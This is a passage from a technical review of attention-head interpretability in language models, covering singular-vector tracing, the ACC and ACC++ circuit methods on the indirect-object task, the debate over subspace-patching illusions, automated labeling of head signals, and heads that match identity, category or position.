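The three-dimensional head from earlier illustrates the filtering. It gave the query token $(3,0,1)$ and the key token $(0,2,1)$ a score of 24, all from the strength-4 pair, which reads the query token's first coordinate. Suppose two earlier heads produced that query token, one by writing $(2,5,0)$ and the other by writing $(1,-5,1)$. The outputs have almost the same length, and their large second coordinates cancel. In the tested subspace, the first head wrote 2 and the second wrote 1, so they contribute 16 and 8 to the score.

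For each token, the trace keeps the smallest set of earlier heads that supplies at least 70% of the total contribution. In this example the first head supplies 67%, so the trace would keep both. It then repeats the calculation for each of these heads that puts more than half of its attention on one token. A branch ends when a head attends diffusely or to the first token of the text.

When Franco and Crovella measured contributions to (9, 9) and (10, 0) using all 64 singular vectors, heads throughout the middle layers scored highly and the known connections did not stand out. When they used only the tested subspaces, (8, 6) stood out for both, and S-inhibition heads (7, 3) and (7, 9) also appeared for (9, 9). A complete trace without this restriction missed most of the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified.

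Franco and Crovella traced 256 IOI prompts, starting from the three name movers. The connections that occurred more than 170 times involved 21 heads. Only 16 of the 26 heads in the original circuit could appear in a trace that started from the name movers, and 11 of those 16 were among the 21 found, for a precision of $11/21 \approx 0.52$ and a recall of $11/16 \approx 0.69$. Both figures are based on heads, so they don't measure whether the connections between the heads are right.

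They also include the three name movers where the trace began. If all three are among the 11, the trace itself found 8 of the 13 remaining heads, along with 10 others, for a precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.62. Picking 18 heads at random from the first ten layers would find about two of the 13. The 10 extra heads may not be mistakes, because the original circuit may be incomplete. One of them, (2, 8), attends to the verb, such as "gave", and feeds both (4, 11) and (8, 6).

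One weakness of the contribution formula for the query token is that it ignores how far the key token extends along $v_k$, which affects how much writing along $u_k$ changes the score. If the key token extends ten times as far along $v_1$ as along $v_2$ and the singular values are equal, writing along $u_1$ raises the score ten times as much as writing the same amount along $u_2$, but the formula counts the two equally. Singular vector tracing also covered only heads, so it couldn't find signals that MLPs had written.

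### What would have to be missing for the attention to stop

In a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Franco and Crovella asked how to find the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, that cause a head to attend to a given token. The head would not have attended to that token if those components had not written into that subspace. They called this attention-causal communication (ACC).

There are infinitely many subspaces to search, and softmax makes it hard to divide an attention weight among its causes. They dealt with the first difficulty by considering only subspaces spanned by the head's singular vectors, and with the second by using relative attention, which is linear. Substituting the sum of component outputs for the query token gives

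$$r_{ij} = \sum_c \sum_{k=1}^{64} (o_{c,i}^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,v_k^\top(x_j - \bar{x}_j),$$

where $o_{c,i}$ is what component $c$ wrote into the query token. Each term now includes what the key token contributes, which the 2024 formula omitted. The method first picks the fewest singular vectors whose terms add up to the whole relative attention. It then picks the fewest components whose contributions within that subspace do the same.

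If those components had not written into the subspace, the relative attention would be zero or less. A token with more than an equal share of the attention always has positive relative attention, so removing the signals must bring the token down to an equal share or below, provided the rest of the head's input stays fixed. This guarantee is unusually strong for interpretability work. Franco and Crovella also note that the method needs only one run of the model, so it can trace a separate circuit for every prompt.

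The drawback of this guarantee is that the circuit often includes unnecessary connections. Relative attention can remain well above zero after a token has lost most of its attention, so the method keeps removing signals long after it needs to, and each extra signal adds a connection.

### Candidates ranked by their effect on attention

ACC++ works with the attention weight itself. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) defines each candidate as one component paired with one singular vector. Head (9, 9) comes after 108 heads, nine MLPs and the starting vector. Pairing these 118 components with 64 singular vectors gives $118 \times 64 = 7{,}552$ candidates for the query token and the same number for the key tokens. The method handles the query and key sides separately. On the key side, removing a candidate removes what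 that component wrote along the singular vector in every available key token, because all of these tokens compete for attention.

A candidate $a$ adds some amount $c_{am}$ to the score of each key token $m$, and the candidates together add up to the exact scores. To divide the weight on key token $j$ among them, ACC++ uses integrated gradients, a standard method for assigning credit in a nonlinear function. It raises all the scores gradually from zero to their real values and adds up each candidate's effect along the way:

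$$\text{credit}_a = \frac{1}{\sqrt{64}}\int_0^1 p_j(t)\Big(c_{aj} - \sum_m p_m(t)\,c_{am}\Big)\,dt.$$

Here $p_m(t)$ is the attention weight on token $m$ when every score is multiplied by $t$. A candidate gets credit for raising token $j$'s score more than it raises the average score, where the average gives the most weight to the strongest competitors, so a candidate that raises every token's score equally gets no credit. The credits add up to token $j$'s actual attention weight minus the weight it would have if all tokens received equal attention.

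Suppose three key tokens have scores of 3, 2 and −10 after the division by $\sqrt{64}$, and the head puts 73% of its attention on the first. One candidate supplied the 3 and the 2, and another supplied the −10:

| Candidate's effect on the three scores | Relative attention supplied | Integrated-gradients credit | Weight on the first token without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3, +2, 0 | 2 | 0.26 | 50% |
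| 0, 0, −10 | 5 | 0.14 | 71% |

Relative attention ranks the second candidate above the first because the second greatly lowered one competitor's attention score, even though that competitor would have received little attention anyway. Integrated gradients reverses the order, which matches the effect of removing each candidate.

These credits set the order in which ACC++ removes candidates until the attention weight falls below its threshold. The removed candidates are the signals for that decision. ACC++ computes the credits only once, so it doesn't always find the smallest set of signals. To build a circuit, it starts with the components that directly affect the model's preference for the correct answer and finds the signals behind each head's attention. It then repeats this for the heads that wrote those signals.

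The circuits have fewer components and connections on average than those from the 2025 method, and they agree with published circuits about as well. They should also be easier to interpret, because most signals use a single singular vector.

### One task, several circuits

Earlier work usually averaged over many prompts to find a single circuit for a task. Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to check whether there is only one. They wrote 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and traced every prompt that the model answered correctly. They described each circuit as a set of connections labeled with the singular vectors involved. They defined the distance between two circuits as the fraction of their combined labeled connections that appear in only one of them. For example, two circuits with 200 labeled connections each, 100 of them shared, are $1 - 100/300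 \approx 0.67$ apart.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups according to which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller groups according to wording, and name order mattered little. Gemma-2 2B showed neither pattern clearly. The groups were more distinct when the circuit descriptions included singular vectors than when they listed only heads and MLPs. Much of the difference between prompts is therefore in which directions the components use.

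Name mover (9, 9) is the clearest case. It does the same job for both name orders, but the query-side signals it receives in typical circuits for the two orders have a negative cosine similarity. This fits Merullo and colleagues' earlier result that one sign along a channel made (9, 9) avoid the first name and the opposite sign made it avoid the second. However, a sign change alone would also reverse the key-side signals, whose similarity is instead close to zero, so the head seems to read partly different directions for the two orders.

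In one of the traced prompts, which begins "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden", the model has to name the person Jack gave a basketball to. Four heads write a signal into "Kelly" that a language model labeled as the second item in a parallel pair, and head (8, 6) writes the matching signal into the last token, "to". Head (9, 9) then attends from "to" to "Kelly". This is the paired test described in the original claim, and the source of each half is known. When the indirect object comes first in the pair, head (9, 9) instead receives more general signals about sentence structure.

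The subspaces a head tests therefore vary even within one simple task. This may partly explain why Franco and Crovella (2024) found as many as 12 recurring singular vector pairs for head (9, 9) when they pooled prompts with both name orders.

Comparing languages gave a similar result. Franco and colleagues translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced it in mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. The model used many of the same heads for all four languages, but some of the signals were specific to one language. Circuits for closely related languages were also more alike. The distance between circuits correlated at 0.83 with how much the languages differ in syntax and at 0.88 with how distantly they are related. The correlations in Gemma-2 2B were almost as high. But four languages make only six pairs, and those pairs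 share languages, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

### The threshold and the missing step through MLPs

The size of an ACC++ circuit depends on an attention threshold that Franco and colleagues chose by eye. They plotted attention weights as multiples of the weight each token would get if attention were spread equally, saw a bend in the curve between 1.5 and 2.5, and set the threshold at 2.5 for IOI and 1.5 for the multilingual prompts. A lower threshold produces larger circuits, and they do not yet have a principled rule for setting it.

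A more serious gap is that ACC++ can find a signal written by an MLP (feedforward layer) but does not trace what made the MLP write it. In its trace of Gemma-2 2B completing "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the MLP in layer 17 writes a signal into "is" that makes head (18, 5) look for geographic associations. The head attends to "Dallas" and brings "Austin" to the last token. The trace explains why the head attended to "Dallas", but not which parts of the prompt led the MLP to write that signal. The attribution graphs in Anthropic (2025) break down MLP computation, and now attention as well, but they rely on a separately trained replacement for the model's MLPs.

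## Whether the subspaces cause attention and carry meaning

Removing a traced signal might leave the head's attention unchanged, or it might lower the attention without changing the model's answer. Even if removing it changes both, the signal's direction might not stand for anything a person can name. Evidence on one of these points does not settle the others. For example, *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a result by Konrad and colleagues in which a linear probe could decode the moral framing of a text from a model's activations, although the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

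### What the algebra already settles

The effect on the attention score follows almost entirely from how the method chooses the subspace and can be derived without running a model. The method keeps the terms that add up to the score, so removing the query token's component in that subspace leaves only the noise terms, which sum to zero or less.

A lower score does not guarantee less attention, though, because the scores of competing key tokens may fall by the same amount. The 2024 method has this problem because it selects terms from the raw score. ACC++ avoids it by removing signals until the attention weight itself falls below a threshold. The drop in attention is then a stopping condition of the search, so it can't also count as independent evidence for the result.

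Both calculations hold the rest of the head's input fixed, so they leave out changes that reach the head through other components. It takes experiments to measure those changes and to show whether the model's answer depends on where the head attends.

### Ablating and boosting signals in GPT-2 small

Franco and Crovella ran such experiments on the connections in their traced IOI circuit. For each connection, they found the part of the earlier head's output that lay in the subspace tested by the later head. They subtracted this part to ablate the connection, or added it a second time to boost the connection. Local interventions changed only the later head's input, while global ones changed the earlier head's output and so could affect every later component. They then measured the change in the model's score for the indirect object minus its score for the subject.

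Ablating almost any of the tested connections made the model worse at the task, and boosting made it better. Connections with larger traced contributions generally had larger effects. The opposite effects of ablating and boosting are useful evidence, because if an arbitrary change damaged the model, the opposite change would be unlikely to improve its performance.

The local interventions changed the residual stream very little. The cosine similarity between a token's vector before and after was generally above 0.999, and the vector's length typically changed by less than 1%. A cosine similarity of 0.999 corresponds to an angle of about 2.6 degrees, or an edit about 4.5% as long as the vector. Such an edit can still be large relative to the part of the vector the head reads, which spans at most 64 of the 768 dimensions.

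As a control, Franco and Crovella repeated the interventions with the same number of singular vectors from the same head, chosen at random from those outside the tested subspace. The comparison shows that the selected directions matter more than the head's other directions. The control is lenient for attention because the selection rule had already excluded those other directions for contributing little to the score or lowering it. The control also doesn't match the size of the edit. A stricter control would remove an equally large component that the head uses but that comes from an unrelated part of the text.

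Interventions on several connections at once gave a rough check of the circuit's structure. Ablating all the traced connections out of head (0, 9) or head (0, 11) globally had a significant effect, and ablating both sets together had a larger one. Local ablations of the same connections had smaller effects, which suggests that the information also reaches the output by other routes. The effects of ablating several connections often added up when the connections lay on parallel paths, but often did not when they lay one after another on the same path. Ablating the connections out of head (2, 8), one of the extra heads in the trace, also changed performance, so that head probably belongs in the trace.

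Franco and colleagues later ran similar interventions with ACC++ signals. Ablating or boosting these signals changed IOI performance more than ablating or boosting random ones. The cosine similarity between the original and edited vectors was close to 0.99, so the edits were about 14% as long as the original vector. Franco and colleagues say the signals often have a measurable effect, which doesn't imply that every signal matters to the answer. ACC++ selects signals for their effect on attention, and the model may not need every attention decision to choose the right name.

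### When attention falls and performance improves

When Franco and Crovella locally ablated the signals entering name mover (9, 6) at the last token, the head's attention score for the indirect object fell, as the algebra requires. But the model's preference for the indirect object over the subject increased, roughly in proportion to the drop in the score. Boosting the signals had the opposite effect. Ablating the same signals globally made performance worse, as it did for other heads.

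Franco and Crovella suggest that (9, 6) has a different role from the other name movers. Alternatively, later heads may be responding to its output. GPT-2 small also contains "negative name movers", which lower the logit of the name that the name movers promote, and they might suppress that name less if (9, 6) writes less of it. A local intervention changes only this head's input, but the head's output still passes through the rest of the model, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

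In either case, this result is evidence against using task performance alone to judge whether a method has found the right subspace. It doesn't count against the tested subspace, because removing that subspace's contents did lower the head's attention.

### Patching through a dormant pathway

An intervention on a subspace can also have exactly the expected effect even though the model does not normally use that subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed this for subspace patching, which replaces an activation's component in a subspace with its value from another prompt.

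Their simplest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

Only the third unit passes the input on to the output. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is *disconnected*. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so it is *dormant*. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which mixes the first two units, changes the hidden units from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$.

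The output is what we would expect if the patch had replaced the represented number, but the third unit still contains 1. The difference between the two inputs appears in the disconnected unit, and the patch transfers half of that difference to the dormant unit.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on IOI. They used distributed alignment search to train a single direction so that patching it would make the model act as though the two names had swapped positions. The direction was in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes little to the task. The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations and only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation space have no effect on its output.

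They also tried two directions in the residual stream just after that layer. They found one by training and calculated the other from the name mover heads themselves. The calculated direction is the one that most efficiently shifts those heads' attention scores from one name to the other.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the correct name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
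| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual-stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Direction from the name movers' scores | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 106.5% | 40.6% |

A reduction above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. The trained MLP direction looks suspicious because patching it had a far larger effect than patching the whole activation, and because most of that effect depended on the direction's disconnected part, which the output weights ignore. The direction from the name movers' scores kept nearly all its effect without its own disconnected part.

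A subspace patch that has a larger effect than a whole-vector patch is a warning sign, but not proof, of an illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that patching the trained residual-stream direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole vector, and Makelov and colleagues consider that direction faithful. The same paper notes that a learned patch can activate a dormant pathway even though the edit is never longer than the natural difference between the two activations. Small edits, like those in the 2024 experiments, therefore don't rule out an illusion by themselves.

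### Whether the illusion is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a model's real representations will usually have a disconnected part too, and finding one doesn't make the representation false.

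They illustrate this with the same small network. The faithful direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, splits into a part that has no effect on the output, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. When they patch along the remainder alone, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. The faithful direction would therefore count as illusory by the test that Makelov and colleagues proposed.

That calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Makelov and colleagues define patching along a subspace using a vector of length one. Rescaling the remainder to that length gives hidden units of $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 5, so the faithful direction passes. The illusory direction also passes, because this network has only one output and every direction that affects it has the same remainder up to scale. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test separates faithful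 directions from illusory ones. Wu and colleagues' more general point doesn't depend on this example.

They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. Patching the MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Patching can reduce the model's preference by a large percentage without changing the answer, especially if the preference was slight. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the preference, so a component matters if patching it halves the preference, even if the answer doesn't flip.

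The replication by Wu and colleagues supports using a graded measure. When they trained a direction on each layer-8 head separately, none flipped any answers, even in the S-inhibition heads that earlier work had identified. Heads 6 and 10 together flipped fewer than 20% of answers, while a direction in the full residual stream after that layer flipped about 70%. Dismissing every component with a near-zero flip rate would therefore mean dismissing the S-inhibition heads. But a graded measure can't show that the MLP direction is part of the model's normal computation, and the near-zero effect of patching the whole MLP suggests that the direction isn't part of it.

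In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a new direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues also object to this experiment. They argue that such a direction may do no more than return the answer from the other prompt, and that it should have to work on facts outside its training set.

### Subspaces that come from a head's own weights

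The illusion can arise only when a direction has a disconnected part. A head's attention score depends on the whole of any of its singular vectors with a nonzero singular value, so no part of such a vector is disconnected from that score. The 2024 experiments also subtracted something that an earlier head had written, instead of importing a value from another prompt. The attention result is therefore much less likely to be this illusion than a result from a trained direction.

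The effect on the answer is harder to interpret if other components can respond to the edit. Suppose an earlier head writes $(4, 0)$ and a later head reads along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The signal is the projection $(2, 2)$, and subtracting it leaves $(2, -2)$. The later head now reads zero, but the second coordinate has changed from 0 to −2. If another component reads that coordinate, a global ablation could change the answer through a pathway that was inactive before the edit. A local ablation prevents this because no other component receives the edited vector, so it is the better test of whether a particular head's use of the subspace matters.

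The name-mover direction tested by Makelov and colleagues is a close relative of the tested subspaces. For one head, and leaving aside layer normalization, the direction that best shifts the attention score from the indirect object (IO) to the subject (S) is

$$\Omega\,(x_{\text{S}} - x_{\text{IO}}),$$

where $x_{\text{S}}$ and $x_{\text{IO}}$ are the vectors of the two names. This is a combination of the head's query-side singular vectors. Patching one such direction, calculated for the three name movers together, flipped 45.1% of answers, compared with 54.8% for the whole 768-dimensional vector. This is some of the best evidence that a very small query-side subspace controls where these heads attend, although it covers only the contrast between two name orders.

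The argument by Wu and colleagues applies differently here. The model may also represent name order in directions that a name mover doesn't read. The tested subspace would then contain only the part of the feature that the head uses, and a person interpreting that part could give it too narrow or too broad a name.

### The names in the key-side subspace of head (9, 9)

According to Franco and Crovella, Beren Millidge and Sid Black had earlier tried to interpret singular vectors from the weights, and succeeded for OV matrices and MLP weights but not for QK matrices. Franco and Crovella instead looked at which tokens have large components along the QK singular vectors when the model processes text. This makes sense because a QK matrix compares intermediate representations, whose directions need not resemble any word in the vocabulary.

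For name mover (9, 9), they measured how much of each token's vector lay in the subspace spanned by the head's 12 recurring key-side singular vectors. This amount, averaged over each token's occurrences, cleanly separated names from all other tokens in the IOI prompts. They found the subspace without using labels for names, so the result supports the idea that the head tests whether a key token is a name.

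The prompts don't show how general the property is, because people's names in these sentences are also almost the only capitalized words after the first word, and the only plausible recipients of a gift. Testing the subspace on cities, companies, pronouns and common nouns such as "teacher" would distinguish between these possibilities. The measure also combines 12 directions and ignores their signs, so it doesn't show what any single direction represents.

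### Several functions in one head

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) studied single directions in *Beyond Components*. They scaled each singular vector pair in GPT-2 small's attention and MLP matrices by a mask value between 0 and 1, and trained the masks to turn off as many directions as possible while keeping the model's output close to the original. On IOI, the model with about 9% of the directions matched the full model's prediction 77% of the time, and accuracy fell from 79% to 70%.

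They interpreted the QK directions in the three name movers by looking at the scores they gave to different tokens. Each head seemed to do several things at once:

| Head | Singular vector pair | Proposed function | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 6) | 1st | Detect the first token | First token's value 20–25 times the others |
| (9, 6) | 7th | Separate names from actions | Average of +3.5 for names, −4.4 for actions |
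| (9, 6) | 28th | Mark prominent names | "Kevin" at 5.2 on first mention, 2.1 on second |
| (9, 9) | 16th | Avoid repeated names | Second mention 2.3 points below the first |
| (10, 0) | 20th | Favor the indirect object | Higher value in 54–59% of cases |

The evidence is stronger for some of these functions than for others. The seventh pair in (9, 6) separates its two groups widely, and the first-token pattern recurs in other heads. The 28th pair is less clear, because the word "and" scored between 2.9 and 3.9, above some repeated names. The 20th pair in (10, 0) does barely better than choosing randomly between two names.

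A head can have several such directions and still fit the claim about low-dimensional subspaces, because it can run several tests at once. The label "name mover" is then incomplete, since the same head can use separate directions to detect names, avoid repetition and attend to the first token when it has nothing to copy.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their masks do not fully separate causal effects from correlations. They intervened most directly on OV directions, not QK directions. Replacing the activations of gender-related directions with those typical of the opposite gender changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". When they also amplified the directions fivefold, every prediction changed in both cases. This shows that singular vectors can control an output, but it doesn't confirm the proposed functions of the QK directions.

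### Labeling thousands of signals

Picking out clear examples by hand gives no idea of how common they are. Franco and colleagues therefore automated the process for ACC++ signals from 100 IOI prompts: 13,406 signals in GPT-2 small, 15,316 in Pythia-160M and 22,223 in Gemma-2 2B. They first paired each signal with the direction it matches on the other token. If $p$ is a unit vector on the query side, its partner is the unit vector $q$ that makes $p^\top\Omega\,q$ largest:

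$$q = \frac{\Omega^\top p}{\|\Omega^\top p\|}.$$

They then searched 10,000 texts from The Pile for the token pairs with the largest values of $(x_i^\top p)(q^\top x_j)$. They gave the 40 highest-scoring examples to a language model, which generated a short description of what the marked tokens had in common.

A second language model judged each description on the 20 highest-scoring examples and 20 random ones. For each example, it decided whether every marked token fitted the description, without being told which group the example came from. Franco and colleagues counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted top-scoring examples more often than random ones by a statistically significant margin.

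They used Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability of a margin at least that large if the judge had accepted the same number of examples regardless of type. They also corrected for the number of signals in each layer, aiming to keep false positives to at most about 5% of the signals that passed.

| Model | Signals counted as interpretable | Median accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
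| GPT-2 small | 63% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-160M | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 31% | 0.60 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The median for sparse autoencoder features was 0.76, but Franco and colleagues took that figure from an earlier study instead of running the features through their own procedure, so the comparison is approximate. Sparse autoencoders also have an advantage because they are trained to separate features, while singular vectors come directly from the head's weights.

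The criterion for calling a signal "interpretable" is easy to meet. Suppose the judge accepts 17 of the 20 top-scoring examples and 9 of the 20 random ones. The accuracy is 0.70, the median for GPT-2 small, and Fisher's test gives a probability of about 0.009. The signal would probably count as interpretable even though its description also seemed to fit nearly half of the random examples. If the judge accepts 16 and 12 instead, the accuracy equals Gemma's median, the probability is about 0.15, and the signal fails. Franco and colleagues say the criterion is meant to distinguish signal from noise, not to measure how good a description is.

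A more serious problem is that the 20 top-scoring examples shown to the judge came from the 40 that the first model had used to write the description. The description could fit those examples and fail on new ones. A fairer test would use high-scoring examples that the first model had not seen. Running the same procedure on random directions would also show how often it finds a pattern where none exists.

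The first model was also too confident. It was told to offer a description only if it was more than 90% certain, yet it declined for fewer than 1% of the signals in each language model. Between 37% and 69% of the signals then failed the test.

Some descriptions are nonetheless convincing, such as "the second item in a parallel pair" for a signal that head (8, 6) sends to head (9, 9). The signal came from the sentence about Jack and Kelly, but its strongest examples in The Pile included the second of several numbered function arguments, the Y coordinate after the X coordinate in computer code, and the protein IRS-2 after IRS-1. These texts have almost nothing else in common with the original sentence, so the direction probably represents something like order in a pair.

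### Why Gemma's signals are harder to label

The figure may be lower for Gemma-2 2B because larger models use more abstract signals. Each example contained only 32 tokens, which may be too few to recognize a property that depends on a whole paragraph. The figure could also be lower because Gemma's singular vectors mix several features, as the theory predicts when features are unevenly spread or when a head responds to more feature pairs than it has dimensions. Such a vector could still cause the head to attend to a token, but its strongest examples would have little in common.

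Model size can't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M are similar in size but their rates differ by 13 percentage points. The three models also differ in training data and architecture, so three results are too few to establish a trend.

If the problem is the short examples or the judge, better labeling should raise the figure for Gemma. If singular vectors mix features, better labeling of single directions will not help much, but a combination of several directions in the same tested subspace might be easier to interpret. That would be consistent with Franco and Crovella's original claim, but the later claim that individual singular vectors align with features would be harder to defend.

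## Heads that match identity, position or quantity

Most of the heads discussed so far respond to a property of a single token, such as being a name. Other heads respond to how two tokens relate: whether they are the same word, how far apart they are, or whether one number is slightly smaller than another. Heads also often attend to the first token for reasons unrelated to the text. The idea that heads test for two small subspaces is most likely to fail in these cases.

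### Matching a whole token

The duplicate-token head (3, 0) spreads its scores over a broad range of singular vector pairs, as Franco and Crovella expected for a head that detects identical tokens.

The simplest QK matrix for this job projects both tokens onto the same 64 perpendicular directions and compares the results:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} (u_k^\top x_i)(u_k^\top x_j).$$

If the two vectors are the same, every term is a square, so none is negative and the counting rule keeps all 64. A different choice of directions could put one word's whole score into a single term, but the same directions would not do this for another word. A head that read only three directions could not distinguish two words that agree along those three.

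Even a projection onto 64 directions discards most of each vector, but a random projection still keeps unrelated vectors apart. After projection onto 64 random directions, two unrelated vectors typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.125 of zero, while identical vectors have a similarity of 1. The closest of 19 unrelated competitors would score about 0.23 on average. If the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary were all unrelated, the closest would score about 0.5, still well below 1. Adler's random codes worked for the same reason. The vectors for real words are not random, however, and related names or spellings are harder to separate.

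Head (3, 0) therefore limits the claim. Its tested subspaces cover most of what it can read, so they are low-dimensional only in the sense that applies to every head. Franco and Crovella explicitly exempted heads of this kind, so it doesn't refute the claim. They published the exemption together with the measurement, so it is less impressive than a prediction made beforehand, but Wang and colleagues had already classified (3, 0) as a duplicate-token head two years earlier.

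One head is also a small sample, and Wang and colleagues listed (0, 1) and (0, 10) as duplicate-token heads too. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) repeated the classification in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* and replaced (0, 10) with (0, 5), which scored highest. Counting the large terms in (0, 1) and (0, 5) would be a fairer test of the explanation.

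### Finding the nearest vector

An exact match is easy to detect because it scores so far above everything else. It is much harder to pick the best of several poor matches. Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna (2024), in *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, give the details of the nearest-neighbor result mentioned earlier. Their task is to return whichever of several vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ is closest to a vector $y$, where all the vectors have length one. Since

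$$\|x_j - y\|^2 = 2 - 2\,x_j^\top y,$$

the closest vector is the one with the largest dot product. A single full-rank head can compute this by using the identity matrix as its QK matrix and making softmax sharp enough to select the winner.

Low-rank heads do badly even when there are only two vectors to choose from. Suppose $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y$ are random vectors in 768 dimensions, and the head must choose whichever of $x_1$ and $x_2$ has the larger dot product with $y$. Both dot products are close to zero, and every dimension contributes equally to the small difference between them. A head that compares only 64 dimensions would choose correctly about 59% of the time. Twelve such heads could cover all 768 dimensions, but each head applies its own softmax before the model adds their outputs, so the model never adds the 12 partial scores.

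Amsel and colleagues prove that this is a general limit. In high dimensions, reaching a relative squared error of $\varepsilon$ with heads of rank $r$ takes at least on the order of $(d/r)^{1/\varepsilon}$ heads. An error of one quarter, for example, takes at least on the order of $(d/r)^4$ heads. The bound holds even if each head can apply any function to the query and an $r$-dimensional projection of the keys, so rotary position encoding and constant offsets do not avoid it. Adding a second, nonlinear layer helps when there are few vectors to compare. In experiments with standard transformers, full-rank models learned the task easily, but splitting one full-rank head into two made performance much worse.

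The task is deliberately unlike language. Its vectors point in every direction equally often, so there are no features for a head to detect. Low rank does little harm to a head that only has to detect whether a token is a name. Amsel and colleagues also cite a result showing that a rank of about $\log N$ is enough for any attention pattern over $N$ tokens in which each token attends to only a few others.

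Heads might specialize in low-dimensional tests partly because the limit makes fine comparisons of whole vectors hard for them. This probably matters more in larger models, because most transformers have a head dimension of 64 to 128, even though the residual stream has grown from 512 dimensions in the original transformer to 8,192 in the largest LLaMA model that Amsel and colleagues mention.

### Same category, different word

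Head (1, 5) in GPT-2 small attends from "cat" to "dog" and "horse", and from "red" to "blue" and "green", but not from "cat" to another "cat". If the text contains no other word from the same category, the head attends to the first token. Its behavior depends almost entirely on which words the tokens are, and averaging out their positions changes it very little.

This is surprising for a head that looks for similarity, since nothing is more similar to a word than the word itself. To see how it is possible, split the QK matrix into a symmetric part $\Omega_{\text{sym}} = (\Omega + \Omega^\top)/2$ and a remainder. The remainder contributes nothing when a vector meets itself, so a word's score with itself is

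$$x^\top \Omega\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(p_i^\top x)^2,$$

where the $p_i$ are the eigenvectors of the symmetric part and the $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues. Unlike singular values, eigenvalues can be negative. A direction with a negative eigenvalue lowers the score of any two tokens that agree along it.

Suppose "animal", "dog" and "cat" each have their own direction, in that order, so that dog is $(1,1,0)$ and cat is $(1,0,1)$. If the QK matrix has 3, −2 and −2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, dog scores 3 with cat, $3-2=1$ with itself, and 0 with a word that has none of these features. The head adds to the score when two words share the category and subtracts from it when they are also the same word.

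Changing the real head's weights supports this explanation. Setting the negative eigenvalues to zero, or multiplying them by −0.5, made words attend more to themselves while the head continued to group words by category. In the example, setting them to zero raises dog's score with itself from 1 to 3, and multiplying them by −0.5 raises it to 4. This intervention is stronger evidence than the number of negative eigenvalues, because 33 out of 64 is about what a random matrix would have.

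The head extends the claim because its test combines a match with a subtraction. Counting only its large terms can be misleading. In a singular value decomposition, an eigenvalue of −2 becomes a singular value of 2 whose query-side and key-side vectors point in opposite directions. When "dog" is compared with itself, the "dog" term is therefore −2, and Franco and Crovella's rule would classify it as noise. The rule would give the same single "animal" term for "dog" with "cat" and for "dog" with itself, omitting the "dog" term that distinguishes the two pairs. The subtraction may also need more dimensions than the match, because it has to distinguish every word in a category from the others.

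### The token before this one

GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, so its heads can test for position the same way they test for other information in it. Previous-token head (4, 11) relies mainly on one pair of singular vectors, and Franco and Crovella take this to mean that detecting adjacent tokens requires only a one-dimensional subspace.

The algebra makes that doubtful. If the query tokens at positions 6 and 7 both have positive projections onto $u_k$, a single term ranks the key tokens in the same order for both. But the query at position 6 should score token 5 above token 6, and the query at position 7 should do the reverse, so one term can't pick out the previous token for both. A likely explanation is that the 2024 method used raw scores, so the dominant term may be one that all the key tokens share. The terms that pick out the previous token may be smaller and more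 numerous. Repeating the measurement with relative attention would settle the question for this head.

### Rotary encoding

Many newer models, including Pythia, Gemma and LLaMA, use rotary position encoding instead of adding position vectors. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs turn quickly and others slowly. With $R_i$ as the rotation for position $i$, the score is

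$$s_{ij} = (R_i W_Q x_i)^\top (R_j W_K x_j) = x_i^\top\,\Omega^{(i-j)}\,x_j, \qquad \Omega^{(i-j)} = W_Q^\top R_i^\top R_j W_K.$$

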